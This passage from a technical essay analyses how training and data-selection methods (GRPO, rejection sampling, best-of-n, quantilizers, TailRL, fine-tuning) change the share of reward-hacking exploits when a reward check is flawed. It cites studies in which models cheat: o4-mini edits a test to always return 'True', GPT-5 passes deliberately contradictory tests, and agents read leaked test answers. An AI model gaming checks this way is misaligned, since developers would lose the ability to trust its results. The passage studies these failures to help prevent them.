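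To find out why, they took the model's correct proofs of the first 800 theorems, ranked each theorem's proofs by their probability under the original model, and checked which had become more likely by the end of training. The most probable proofs had often become more likely, but the least probable almost never had. The model had sampled all of these proofs in training and earned a reward for them, so a failure to sample cannot explain the difference.

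He and colleagues call this pattern rank bias. It surprised them because nothing in GRPO's objective favors probable answers, and they suspect it comes from the way the optimizer works. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, report a related effect in which correct answers sometimes gain very little probability under GRPO or even lose some.

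He and colleagues tried two repairs. The first was an "unlikeliness reward", which reduces the reward for a correct proof by up to 25%, with the largest reduction for the most probable proof in the group. Incorrect proofs still get no reward. The second was to make two or three passes over each batch. The first steps push the probable proofs up to the clipping limit, and later steps mainly affect the rare ones. Clipping slows the rise of a rare answer, but it can also help that answer by stopping the more probable ones first.

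The table shows how many theorems each version solved at least once during training.

| Training | Theorems solved (of 9,600) |
|---|---|
| No training | 7,707 |
| Standard GRPO | 7,860 |
| Two passes per batch | 8,008 |
| Three passes per batch | 8,006 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 8,023 |
| Unlikeliness reward and two passes | 8,065 |

The last four versions also had a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model. In a separate run, that penalty alone prevented the decline at 512 attempts but brought no substantial improvement. Each extra pass added about 70 seconds to a training step, and training became unstable with four.

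Combining the unlikeliness reward with two passes reversed the rank bias, so rare proofs became more likely than common ones to gain probability. Extra passes alone left the bias in place but strengthened all the updates enough to raise the probability of rare proofs as well.

He et al. say that their improved recipe also substantially outperforms standard expert iteration, but they give no figures. It would be useful to know whether expert iteration raises the probability of the rare proofs that GRPO neglects, but a count of solved theorems would not be enough to tell.

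The study is only indirect evidence about exploits, because it ranks proofs by the probability of their exact text. A low-ranked proof may just be an unusual wording of a common approach.

### When the protection fails

Lean accepts only valid proofs, so overlooking a rare success there only hurts training. With a flawed check, the same tendency could keep a rare exploit rare, and a fix such as the unlikeliness reward could remove that protection. But the protection depends on how the exploit's reward and frequency compare with those of honest solutions.

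Even if the check rewards every success equally, an exploit can have an advantage over honest attempts because it may succeed more reliably. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) treats a model as a mixture of fixed strategies and proves that a policy gradient eventually eliminates every strategy whose average reward is below the highest. If all the failures in the date task are honest attempts, then attempting the task honestly earns 0.3 on average, while special-casing the tests earns 1. In such a mixture, special-casing eventually replaces honest attempts, but it grows slowly at first because its growth is proportional to its current weight.

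The earlier calculation gave the opposite result because it modeled failure as a separate action that the policy could stop choosing. A real model can only learn gradually to make fewer mistakes, so the outcome may depend on whether it becomes good at calendar arithmetic before special-casing becomes common.

Some exploits also earn a higher reward than legitimate answers. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested several algorithms with a template that earned an extreme reward. GRPO was the most consistently resistant, though its reward-hacking rate was still around 50%, and RLOO was the most vulnerable. They differ because GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards and RLOO doesn't. If one of N answers earns a reward of R and the others earn nothing, its advantage in GRPO is √(N−1), however large R is, whereas in RLOO it grows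 in proportion to R.

The drift offers no protection either when honest successes are rare. The model never solves the harder version of the date task honestly, so only the difficulty of sampling the exploit keeps the model from learning it. Once a lone success appears, GRPO gives it extra weight.

The drift favors exploits when they outnumber honest successes. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes an experiment in which a flawed check initially accepted 69.5% of a model's answers, though only 30.5% were correct, so exploits made up 56% of the accepted answers. After 20 rounds of GRPO, with only 320 sampled answers in total, the check accepted 99.4% of answers and only 2.2% were correct, which raised the exploit share to 98%. All five repetitions moved in the same direction.

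## What a pass-or-fail filter does to the share of exploits

A pass-or-fail filter discards failed answers but leaves the ratio of exploits to honest successes unchanged. An exploit can therefore be very rare among a model's answers and still make up most of the training data for a prompt, if honest successes on that prompt are even rarer. The effect on the whole dataset depends on how many examples the developers take from each prompt.

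### The share on one prompt

In the analysis by Davis and Recht, filtering raises the probability of each accepted answer y from π(y) to π(y)/p. Adding up π(y)/p over all the exploits gives h/p, and adding it up over all the honest successes gives l/p. Since p = h + l, the exploit share is

h/(h + l).

Filtering raises the shares of exploits and legitimate solutions by the same factor, 1/p, so the odds between them stay at h to l. In the date task, the odds are 1 to 600 both among the model's answers and in the training set. The number of samples does not change these odds, because each surviving answer is an exploit with probability h/(h + l), however many others survive.

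The table below keeps h at 1 in 2,000 and makes the date task harder by lowering l. The last column gives the chance that at least one of 64 samples succeeds. If none do, the prompt adds nothing to the training set.

| Honest success rate, l | Exploit share among successes | Chance of a success in 64 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.17% | nearly 100% |
| 0.05 | 1.0% | 96% |
| 0.005 | 9.1% | 30% |
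| 0.0005 | 50% | 6% |
| 0 | 100% | 3% |

The model special-cases the tests equally often in every row. The share rises only because honest solutions become rarer.

When the model never solves a prompt honestly, only exploits can pass, but such prompts seldom yield a training example. If every prompt gets the same number of samples, the accepted answers come mostly from easy prompts, as Yao, Hao and colleagues (2025) note in *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL*. Developers usually consider this skew a defect, and several of the selection rules below are meant to correct it.

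### Keeping all, one or a few successes per prompt

The exploit share of a whole dataset is the average of the prompts' shares, weighted by the number of examples each prompt contributes. Suppose developers draw 64 samples for each of 10,000 prompts, and each sample exploits the check with probability 0.0001. The model solves 9,000 of the prompts honestly half the time and never solves the other 1,000 honestly. The exploit share is 0.02% on the solvable prompts and 100% on the unsolvable ones.

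The simplest rule, keeping every success, yields about 288,000 honest solutions and 64 exploits, so exploits make up 0.02% of the total. Of the exploits, 58 come from solvable prompts and six from unsolvable ones. REINFORCE would give exploits the same share of its weight, because it also counts every success equally.

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, measured the share of exploits in a dataset built this way. They had OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini solve arithmetic puzzles by combining given numbers to reach a target. The model wrote its expression in one file and a second file tested it, but the model could edit both. Out of about 16,000 attempts, they kept all 15,599 that passed the test. They then checked each expression against the original puzzle and found that about 1.2% of the kept answers, nearly 190, were exploits. They noticed that o4-mini sometimes cheated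 when it could not find a solution, for instance by making the test always return "True".

Another rule is to keep one success per prompt, chosen at random. The 9,000 solvable prompts then supply 9,000 examples, of which about two are exploits. On an unsolvable prompt, 64 samples include an exploit 0.64% of the time, so these prompts add about six more exploits. The exploit share rises to 0.09%, about four times as high as before, because exploits fall only from 64 to about eight while honest examples fall by a factor of 32.

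Singh and colleagues used this rule in a side experiment that compared the model's solutions with human ones. The model had solved about 5,000 of the 7,500 training problems at least once, and they picked one correct solution for each solved problem. A developer can also weight these prompts equally without discarding any solutions, by averaging over each prompt's successes before averaging over prompts. The algorithm of Yao and colleagues does this, and the factor 1/p comes from the same averaging.

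In their main experiments, Singh and colleagues sampled 32 solutions to each mathematics problem and 64 to each coding problem. As a compromise, they kept at most 10 correct solutions per problem. They explained that without this cap, the easier problems would have supplied far more of the data. In the example, a cap of 10 leaves 90,000 honest solutions and about 24 exploits, a share of 0.03%. The cap discards more than two-thirds of the successes on solvable prompts but none on unsolvable prompts, because those almost never have more than one success.

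Random selection of this kind changes only the mix of prompts. On any prompt, an example is still an exploit with probability h/(h + l).

### Removing duplicates

Removing duplicates can also change the share of exploits within a prompt. In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) sampled 100 solutions to each problem in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems. They discarded solutions with a wrong answer or a wrong calculation, then kept one solution for each distinct list of equations. Lists with the same equations in a different order counted as distinct.

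This removed most of the data. A 7-billion-parameter model produced an average of 53.3 correct solutions per problem, of which 5.25 were distinct. A 33-billion-parameter model produced 88.7, of which only 2.78 were distinct. Training on the smaller dataset took much less time and gave better results for three of the four models compared.

A rare exploit tends to survive deduplication, because an answer that occurs only once has no duplicates. Suppose one of the 53.3 correct solutions from the smaller model were an exploit with its own list of equations. Removing duplicates would raise its share of the solutions kept for that problem from 1.9% to 19%. For the larger model, the share would rise from 1.1% to 36%.

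In the 10,000-prompt example, suppose five distinct honest solutions remain for each solvable prompt. All 64 exploits also remain, since two exploits rarely occur on the same prompt. The exploit share is then 0.14%, higher than with one success per prompt.

If a common exploit always takes the same form, however, deduplication would reduce a hundred copies of it to one. The outcome therefore depends on what counts as a duplicate. Programs that special-case the tests may differ only in the order of their if-statements, and comparing their exact text would keep them all.

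Yuan and colleagues also pooled the solutions of four models before removing duplicates, which raised the number of distinct solutions to 12.84 per problem. If the check were flawed, an exploit produced by only one of the four models could enter the training data of all of them.

### Sampling until every prompt has a success

A quota goes further than a cap because developers must keep sampling on hard prompts until they have enough successes. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced one in *DART-Math* to counter the bias toward easy problems. They sampled from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model until each problem had 40 correct answers or reached a sampling limit. Sampling every problem equally often had found a correct answer to 62.9% of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems, and the quota raised this to 99.1%.

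The extra data on hard problems helped. Across six benchmarks, two general-purpose models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored 3 to 4.5 points higher on average than the same models trained on an equally large dataset from equal sampling. The gain was about one point for a larger model and for one that already specialized in mathematics. Ensuring that every hard problem had at least one solution did not help much, so developers have a reason to set the quota well above one.

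If the check is flawed, sampling to a quota also adds examples from unsolvable prompts. Suppose the developers in the example keep sampling each prompt until they get one success. A solvable prompt takes two samples on average. An unsolvable prompt takes about 10,000, and its success is always an exploit. The dataset then contains 1,002 exploits among 10,000 examples, or 10%. This is about 450 times the share from keeping every success, although the model and the check are the same. A quota of 40 would give the same share but take 40 times as many samples.

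Tong and colleagues built a second dataset, in which the quota grows in proportion to the failure rate and reaches 192 for the hardest problems. In the example, the model fails twice as often on unsolvable prompts as on solvable ones, so each unsolvable prompt would get twice as many examples as a solvable one, and the exploit share would rise to 18%.

These figures assume that the developers never give up on a prompt. With a limit of 2,048 samples per prompt, only 185 of the 1,000 unsolvable prompts would yield an exploit, and the share of exploits would be 2% with a quota of one. With a quota of 40 and the same limit, the share would be 0.08%, because each solvable prompt supplies 40 examples and each unsolvable prompt supplies an average of 0.2.

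Limits can be generous, though. Tong and colleagues report that a limit of 2,048 would have required about 5 million samples, but they drew about 150 million, an average of 10,000 for each of roughly 15,000 problems. That is enough to find an exploit that occurs once in 10,000 attempts. They check only the final answer, and they acknowledge in a footnote that a correct answer does not guarantee correct reasoning.

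More recent pipelines also direct extra samples to hard problems. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a version of rejection sampling that does this iteratively for mathematics. Yao and colleagues' method first draws a few trial samples per prompt to estimate the success rate, p, and the size of the gradient. It then divides a fixed budget among the prompts to minimize noise in the overall gradient. For prompts with gradients of equal size, the number of samples is roughly proportional to 1/√p. In their tests, the method reached the same accuracy as equal sampling in a quarter to half of the training steps.

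Their formula also includes a penalty that reduces the number of samples to zero as the success rate approaches zero. They reason that prompts with such low success rates are either far too hard for the model or impossible to check properly, for example because the reference answer is wrong. The penalty would also keep out many exploits. With 32 trial samples per prompt, one of the settings they used, about 997 of the 1,000 unsolvable prompts in the example would show no success and get no further samples. On the other three, a trial sample would be an exploit, so the prompt would look hard but solvable. Depending on the strength of the penalty, these three could each get more samples than an easy prompt.

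### Exploit rates on harder tasks

The example assumes that the exploit is equally likely on every prompt. In several recent experiments, models exploited the check more often on harder tasks.

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, varied the difficulty directly. They had five models play three puzzle games with access to a simulated file system, where they planted the solution and a copy of the game's source code with an exploitable bug. They made Wordle harder by allowing fewer guesses, the Tower of Hanoi by adding disks, and the sliding 15-puzzle by shuffling it more. For most models and games, the hack rate rose steadily over five levels of difficulty. This rate is only a rough guide to h, however, because each combination had only ten runs and a run counted as a hack if the model merely opened the solution file, whether or not it went on to win.

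*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) likewise found that coding models rarely attempted exploits on easy problems and that more of the models did so on harder ones.

*SpecBench* (2026) covers much longer coding tasks and scores the severity of reward hacking in percentage points. The worst case was 21 points among tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and 100 points among those with more than 25,000. The paper attributes this difference more to the number of ways the parts have to work together than to the difficulty of individual parts. Less capable models also tended to hack more. They presumably have fewer honest successes too, and both effects would raise the share of exploits among their successes.

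The next table shows the 10,000-prompt example with the exploit's probability raised tenfold to 0.001 on the unsolvable prompts and kept at 0.0001 on the others.

| Selection rule | Share if h is the same everywhere | Share if h is ten times as high on unsolvable prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Every success | 0.02% | 0.04% |
| At most 10 per prompt | 0.03% | 0.09% |
| Distinct successes (five honest ones per solvable prompt) | 0.14% | 0.27% |
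| One per prompt | 0.09% | 0.70% |
| Sample until one success, limit of 2,048 | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Sample until one success, no limit | 10% | 10% |

With this change, the share of exploits rises most, nearly eightfold, when the filter keeps one success per prompt. Sampling without a limit gives the same share as before, since it already found an exploit for every unsolvable prompt, but each exploit now takes about 1,000 samples to find instead of 10,000.

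*BAITBENCH* (2026) plants shortcuts in machine-learning tasks for AI agents. Its results seem to point the other way, at least partly because of its definition of reward hacking. Across all tasks, 57.1% of the judges' verdicts classed the submitted solution as reward hacking, but only 16.3% did on a task whose data contained no signal to learn, so that honest work could do no better than chance. Agents on that task often read the test-set answers and used them to choose between candidate models. The judges were told not to count this in itself as hacking if the submitted solution did not incorporate the leaked answers and performed near chance on other data.

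### Impossible tasks

For some prompts, the check is wrong and no honest solution can pass. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) created such prompts on purpose for *ImpossibleBench*. They took coding tasks from two existing benchmarks and altered the tests to contradict the written description, either by changing one expected output or by adding a test that conflicts with an existing one. They told the models to follow the description if the two disagreed, so any solution that passes is an exploit. This makes l zero and the exploit share 100%, and the pass rate measures h directly.

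The exploit rates were often high. When Zhong and colleagues changed one expected output in the tests, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks based on SWE-bench, which involve bugs in real software projects, but only 2.9% of those based on LiveCodeBench, which are self-contained programming problems. With conflicting tests, it passed 54% of the SWE-bench tasks. The models could read and edit the tests and resubmit after a failure. Hiding the tests reduced the pass rate to near zero.

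The wording of the instructions also had a large effect. On the LiveCodeBench tasks with conflicting tests, GPT-5 passed 92% under a loose prompt and 1% under a strict one that told it to stop and explain if it found a flawed test. The probability h therefore depends on the model, its prompt and its tools, and developers who change any of these before sampling also change the exploit share.

Models exploited the impossible versions of easier SWE-bench tasks more often, the opposite of what Zhong and colleagues expected. They suggest that on a hard task, a model may need time to understand the code before it can find a shortcut. This finding need not conflict with the results from the puzzle games, where difficulty made honest success less likely but left the planted solution file equally easy to find. In *ImpossibleBench*, honest success is impossible at every level, so only the difficulty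 of the exploit can vary. When honest success and the exploit both get harder, h and l may both fall, and the share of exploits depends on which falls faster.

A reliable exploit also reverses the effect of caps. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 coding tasks have wrong tests and that a model exploits those tests in 76% of its samples. It solves the other 9,900 tasks honestly half the time and never exploits them. With 64 samples per task, keeping every success gives an exploit share of 1.5%, and keeping one per task gives 1%. The share falls because caps and quotas shift weight toward prompts with low success rates, and here the exploited tasks have the higher success rate. A rule that drops prompts with hardly any successes would not remove these tasks, because their 76% pass rate makes them look easier than the rest.

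## What best-of-n selection does to a rare top-scoring answer

A pass-or-fail check gives exploits and honest solutions the same score, so a sampled exploit is as likely to enter the training data as a sampled honest solution. With graded rewards, an exploit can outscore every honest answer. Suppose the developers in the date example also reward speed. A program that special-cases the tests does no calendar arithmetic, so it may run faster than any honest solution. If it does, and the developers draw n answers and keep the one with the highest reward, they will keep the exploit whenever it is among the n.

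The chance that the winner is an exploit is therefore the chance of drawing at least one,

1 − (1−h)^n.

In the date task, where the chance h that a sample is an exploit is 1 in 2,000, picking the top-scoring answer from 64 samples selects an exploit 3.2% of the time. Under the pass-or-fail check, exploits made up 0.17% of the successes, no matter how many samples the developers drew.

### The n-fold limit

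If each draw has probability h of being an exploit, n draws contain nh exploits on average, and the chance of drawing at least one is at most nh. One round of best-of-n therefore multiplies the probability of a rare answer by at most n. This limit holds for any scoring rule, even one designed to favor the exploit, because the winner must be one of the n draws.

Best-of-n selection multiplies a rare, top-scoring exploit's probability h by (1 − (1−h)^n)/h, which is close to the limit and matches the expression in the MaxRL analysis. In the date task, this factor is 63 with 64 samples but only about 800 with 1,024, because at that size the exploit is already selected 40% of the time and some sets of samples contain it more than once.

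An exploit that outscores most answers but not the best ones gains much less from selection. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact probability that a particular answer wins as F^n − G^n, where F is the probability that a random answer scores no higher than this one and G is the probability that it scores strictly lower. For a top-scoring exploit, F is 1 and G is 1−h, which gives the formula above. For a rare exploit that outscores 90% of answers, selection multiplies its probability by about n × 0.9^(n−1), which is 3.9 with ten samples, 3.3 with 16 and only 0.08 with 64. Drawing more samples thus removes mediocre exploits from the training data and favors those that score highest.

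### Averages and single runs

The n-fold limit applies to the average over many possible training runs, and a single run can differ greatly from that average. Suppose an exploit has a probability of one in a million on every prompt, and the developers draw 16 answers to each of 10,000 prompts. On average, exploits make up 16 in a million of the winners, or 0.16 per training set of 10,000. About 85% of runs contain no exploits. The other 15% usually contain exactly one, which is then 1 in 10,000 training examples, a hundred times its original probability.

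How uneven the outcome is depends on the number of prompts:

| Prompts, with 16 samples each | Runs with at least one exploit | Average increase in the exploit's share in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.6% | about 1,000-fold |
| 10,000 | 15% | 108-fold |
| 100,000 | 80% | 20-fold |
| 1,000,000 | nearly 100% | 16-fold |

A small dataset probably won't contain the exploit, but if it does, that example makes up a larger share of the training data. A typical run resembles the average only with about a million prompts.

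A pass-or-fail check would have scored the exploit the same as every other passing answer. If 30% of answers pass and the developers keep one success per prompt at random, an exploit that the model has produced gets into the training set only about one time in five. The share of runs that train on an exploit then falls from 15% to about 3%.

### Sampling from the top fraction

*New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a similar limit in the quantilizer, an AI safety proposal by the institute's researcher Jessica Taylor. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, for example weighted by how likely a person is to take them. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q. Taylor was concerned that an agent that maximizes an incomplete measure of what people want may find a harmful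 action that scores extremely well.

A quantilizer chooses only from the top fraction q of actions, which multiplies the probability of each of those actions by 1/q and rules out the rest. Since no action's probability rises by more than a factor of 1/q, the expected value of any harm that the utility measure leaves out can't either. If q is 0.1, the expected harm is at most 10 times that of the ordinary distribution, and if q is 0.01, at most 100 times. Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal under this limit, because an agent does best by raising the probability of the highest-scoring actions by the full factor and dropping everything else.

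Best-of-n gives the same guarantee with n in place of 1/q. A pass-or-fail filter is also a quantilizer, with q equal to the success rate p, which explains the factor of 1/p in the earlier sections. So is a filter with a threshold on a graded reward, such as the one in ReST. If one answer in 1,000 exceeds the threshold, filtering makes each such answer 1,000 times as likely.

The limit again applies only on average. Suppose the developers pool the 160,000 answers from the example above and keep the top 1%, or 1,600. A top-scoring exploit becomes 100 times as common on average, but in a run that samples the exploit once, it makes up 1 in 1,600 training examples, which is 625 times its original probability.

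*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilization on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In one, the goal was to make a one-legged robot hop forward, but the reward measured how far it leaned forward. The quantilizers were neural networks trained to imitate the top-scoring fraction of games played by people, which amounts to filtered fine-tuning on human samples. Reinforcement learning led to reward gaming in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better on the true objective.

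With q at 0.01, the quantilizer clearly beat imitation of all the human games on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. Carey also showed that the theoretical guarantee requires a limit on how far the flawed reward can underestimate true performance. Only a pinball task met this condition, and quantilizers did not do best there.

MIRI also notes that a quantilizer is only as safe as its starting distribution and behaves poorly in repeated games. Repeated selection is a problem for best-of-n too, since two rounds of best-of-16 can make a rare top-scoring answer up to 256 times as likely.

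### Why the usual measure of drift misses rare exploits

Researchers usually measure how far selection shifts a model's distribution of answers by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over answers drawn from the new distribution. Best-of-n multiplies no answer's probability by more than n, so the divergence cannot exceed log n.

A tighter figure follows from ranking the answers. Let u be the fraction of the original model's answers that a given answer outscores. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of answers at rank u by n·u^(n−1), provided that each exact answer is improbable. The average of log u among the winners is −1/n, so the divergence is

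log n + (n−1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n−1)/n.

Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula is an upper bound on the divergence, though many papers have treated it as exact. If a model has two equally likely answers, the divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when n draws are unlikely to include the same answer twice, which is normally true of long texts.

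Beirami and colleagues also analyzed sampling until an answer reaches a reward threshold, which has the same effect as a quantilizer. The table compares the two methods, again assuming that each individual answer is improbable. The win rate is the probability of outscoring a random answer from the original model.

| Selection rule | Largest increase for a rare answer | KL divergence | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
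| Best of 16 | 16-fold | 1.84 | 94.1% |
| Random answer from the top 1/16 | 16-fold | 2.77 | 96.9% |
| Random answer from the top 16% | 6.3-fold | 1.84 | 92.0% |

For the same divergence, best-of-n has a higher win rate than sampling from the top fraction, and Beirami and colleagues consider it the better method on this measure. But it also lets a top-scoring exploit become 16 times as likely, compared with 6.3 times under sampling from the top fraction. If the developers instead cap the increase at 16-fold, sampling from the top fraction has the higher win rate, as Taylor's optimality result implies.

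The divergence barely reflects rare exploits because it is an average. With best-of-16, an exploit with a probability of one in a million contributes about 0.00004 to a total of 1.84. In one example constructed by Beirami and colleagues, a model has five possible answers, and the best has a probability of 1 in 10,000. As n increases, the divergence levels off early and stays flat until n approaches 10,000, when the best answer starts to appear and the divergence climbs again.

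### Over-optimization

If an exploit outscores every honest answer, drawing more samples improves the winner at first and then makes it worse. A simple model shows the turning point. Suppose the true quality of honest answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the check measures it correctly. One answer in 2,000 is an exploit that gets the highest score but has a true quality of 0. The best of n honest answers has an average quality of n/(n+1), so the winner's average quality is

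(1−h)^n × n/(n+1).

| Samples, n | Chance that the winner is an exploit | Average true quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.2% | 0.80 |
| 16 | 0.8% | 0.93 |
| 64 | 3.2% | 0.95 |
| 256 | 12% | 0.88 |
| 1,024 | 40% | 0.60 |

The measured reward rises throughout the table, but true quality peaks at about 44 samples. The peak is near 1/√h, where h is the probability that a sample is an exploit, and well below the 2,000 samples it takes on average to find one. Past the peak, an extra sample improves the best honest answer so little that even a small added risk of an exploit outweighs the gain. For an exploit with a probability of one in a million, the peak would be at about 1,000 samples.

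Researchers call this pattern reward over-optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is an early reference. Sessa and colleagues cite it for the point that a larger n improves performance until selection starts to over-optimize the reward.

Gao and colleagues also compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning. According to Beirami and colleagues, in this and later comparisons best-of-n achieved a given win rate with less divergence than reinforcement learning, even when reinforcement learning included a penalty for moving away from the original model. Some published comparisons used the formula above as the exact divergence, so they may have understated best-of-n's advantage. These comparisons are not very informative about rare exploits, which barely affect win rate or divergence.

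### Distilling best-of-n into a model

The simplest way to distill best-of-n is to fine-tune the model on the selected answers, as RAFT does. Xiong and colleagues note that Meta used this approach for Llama 2, its 2023 language model.

BOND, a method from Sessa and colleagues, adds a policy gradient to this. The two parts minimize different versions of the KL divergence between the model and the best-of-n distribution, and they treat a rare exploit differently.

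The fine-tuning loss averages over the best-of-n winners and penalizes the model for giving any of them a low probability. If one of the winners is an exploit, the model is therefore trained to produce it, even if it would otherwise almost never do so again.

The policy-gradient part of BOND averages over the model's own answers, so an exploit has no effect on it until the model produces one. BOND bases an answer's reward on its rank, which it estimates by drawing more answers to the same prompt and counting how many score no higher. In an experiment on summarizing news articles, Sessa and colleagues drew 16 answers for this estimate. A top-scoring exploit would beat all 16, but many good honest answers would too, and they would all get the same reward.

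In theory, this reward is the logarithm of the rank, apart from a small correction. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that it is more robust to reward hacking than an ordinary reward, for two reasons. First, only the order of the scores matters, so an exploit with an enormous score gets no more reward than one that narrowly beats the best honest answer. Second, the logarithm penalizes bad answers more than it rewards excellent ones. Moving from the 90th percentile to the top adds only 0.1 to the reward, whereas falling from the middle to the bottom 1% subtracts 3.9. These properties would limit the damage from extreme scores, but a rare top-scoring exploit would still become about n times as likely as before, because BOND's target is the best-of-n distribution.

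In the summarization experiment, with n set to 8, combining the two parts brought the model close to the best-of-n distribution by both measures of divergence. Fine-tuning on winners alone raised the reward ranks of the model's answers more slowly.

### TailRL

A policy gradient can also favor rare top scores without a separate dataset of winners. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, from September 2026, introduces TailRL, an algorithm that extends MaxRL from pass-or-fail to graded rewards. TailRL treats a reward between 0 and 1 as a series of pass-or-fail checks, one for each threshold. It maximizes the log probability that an answer exceeds a threshold, averaged over all thresholds.

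The gradient has the same form as the MaxRL series, with best-of-k, the expected highest reward among k answers, in place of pass@k:

∇(best-of-1) + ½ ∇(best-of-2) + ⅓ ∇(best-of-3) + …

As in MaxRL, N samples per prompt give the first N terms. A threshold that answers exceed with probability p therefore gets a weight of (1 − (1−p)^N)/p. This weight is at most N, so the n-fold limit applies here too.

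To compute the weights, TailRL divides one unit of credit at each reward threshold equally among the answers that exceed it. Suppose 15 honest answers have a reward of 0.4 and one exploit has a reward of 1. All 16 answers share the credit for thresholds below 0.4, so each gets 0.4/16, or 0.025. The exploit alone gets the remaining 0.6 for thresholds from 0.4 to 1, which brings its weight to 0.625. REINFORCE would give the honest answers the same 0.025 but the exploit only 1/16, or 0.0625. In practice, TailRL also subtracts the average weight, which makes the honest answers' weights negative.

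The emphasis on rare successes helps when the reward is sound. In one experiment, small models were trained to find the shortest path through a maze, with partial credit for getting closer to the goal or taking a longer route. The models had different amounts of pretraining, so their initial rates of finding a shortest path ranged from about 1% to 0.01%. TailRL learned the task from the weakest starting points, while GRPO and RLOO failed to improve reliably. The differences narrowed at higher starting rates.

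The weakest model started with a 0.01% chance of finding a shortest path on each attempt, but each training step used 256 mazes with 16 attempts at each, so it still found one about once every two steps. From a starting rate of 0.024%, TailRL learned with 16 attempts per maze but barely improved with four.

Another experiment trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to make programs run faster. The reward for a correct program was its speedup over the original, so copying the original earned 1. Before training, 23.5% of the model's answers were correct but no faster, and only 2.1% were correct and faster. The models trained with GRPO and RLOO learned to copy the original. The model trained with TailRL learned to write faster programs and reached an average reward of 2.92, although it made more mistakes. On new problems, its best answer out of 1,024 was 7.7 times as fast as the original on average,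 while the best answers from the GRPO and RLOO models were no faster than the original.

The paper discusses flawed rewards only briefly. It describes copying the input as reward gaming and notes that hard selection against an imperfect reward eventually reduces true quality. In this experiment, copying was common and earned a moderate reward, while faster programs were rare and earned a high one. If an exploit were rare and earned a high reward, TailRL would reinforce it just as strongly as it reinforced the faster programs. None of the paper's four main experiments was designed to test this.

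The researchers guarded against one source of false high scores by measuring speed on a simulated processor, which always gives the same result for the same program. On a real machine, timing noise would occasionally have made an ordinary program appear fast, and TailRL would have given that program extra weight.

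## What fine-tuning on a fixed set of selected answers does

Once an exploit is in a fixed training set, training can reinforce it repeatedly even if the model never produces it again. Developers often train on the set more than once (five times for *Marathoner*), and each pass raises the log-probability of every answer in it.

### A target that stays in place

Supervised fine-tuning maximizes the average log-probability of the selected answers, which is highest when the model gives each answer as often as it appears in the training set. In the simple policy with a stored preference for each kind of answer, a full pass changes each preference by the step size times the difference between that kind's share of the training set and its current probability. Training therefore stops raising the model's exploit rate when that rate reaches the exploits' share of the training set. In the date task,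 the rate rises from 0.05% to 0.17%.

A language model can distinguish between prompts, however, and the training set usually has only a few answers to each. If the only answer to a prompt is an exploit, the exploit share on that prompt is 100%. Training then raises the probability of that answer until the model always gives it or the developers stop training. Unlike PPO and GRPO, plain fine-tuning has no clipping to interrupt this increase.

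The harder date task, which the model never solves honestly, shows how much difference a stored exploit makes. Suppose training adjusts a single number, the log-odds of the exploit, with a step size of 0.1, and follows the average update. The table gives the approximate number of updates needed to raise the exploit's probability from 1 in 2,000 to 50%.

| Training | Updates |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on one stored exploit | 86 |
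| 16 fresh samples per update, dividing by the number of successes | 1,300 |
| Fresh samples, REINFORCE | 20,000 |

The first two methods give a single success the same weight, so the 15-fold gap between them comes from having to find the exploit again. The further gap to REINFORCE comes from the divisor.

But five passes are far fewer than 86, and at this step size they would raise the exploit's probability only to about 1 in 1,200. In a real run, the increase depends on the learning rate and on how many similar exploits are in the data.

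### The weight of one over the probability

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, rewrote supervised fine-tuning as a policy gradient. Let y* be the stored answer to a prompt. Fine-tuning follows the gradient ∇log π(y*). To express this as an average over the model's own samples, they multiply and divide by the answer's probability:

∇log π(y*) = Σ π(y) × (1[y = y*] / π(y)) × ∇log π(y), summed over all answers.

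The term 1[y = y*] is 1 for the stored answer and 0 for every other answer. The right-hand side is therefore the REINFORCE gradient for a reward that is 1 only when the model reproduces the stored answer exactly, with an extra weight of 1/π(y). *GFT* (2026) contains the same derivation and describes fine-tuning as a degenerate form of reinforcement learning with very sparse rewards and high variance.

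For an answer with a probability of 1 in 2,000, the weight is 2,000, which makes up for the 1,999 draws out of 2,000 in which policy-gradient training would have missed the answer. The update itself is just ∇log π(y*), which in the simple policy never changes a preference by more than the step size. Wu and colleagues argue that the weight makes gradients excessively large when the model gives an answer a low probability, but the update is large only in comparison with the average policy-gradient update.

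On the first step over fresh samples, the weight 1/π(y) cancels out. An accepted answer y makes up a fraction π(y)/p of the selected data on average, so multiplying by the weight gives 1/p, the same for exploits and honest solutions. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, likewise proved that fine-tuning on fresh successes moves the model in the same direction as REINFORCE.

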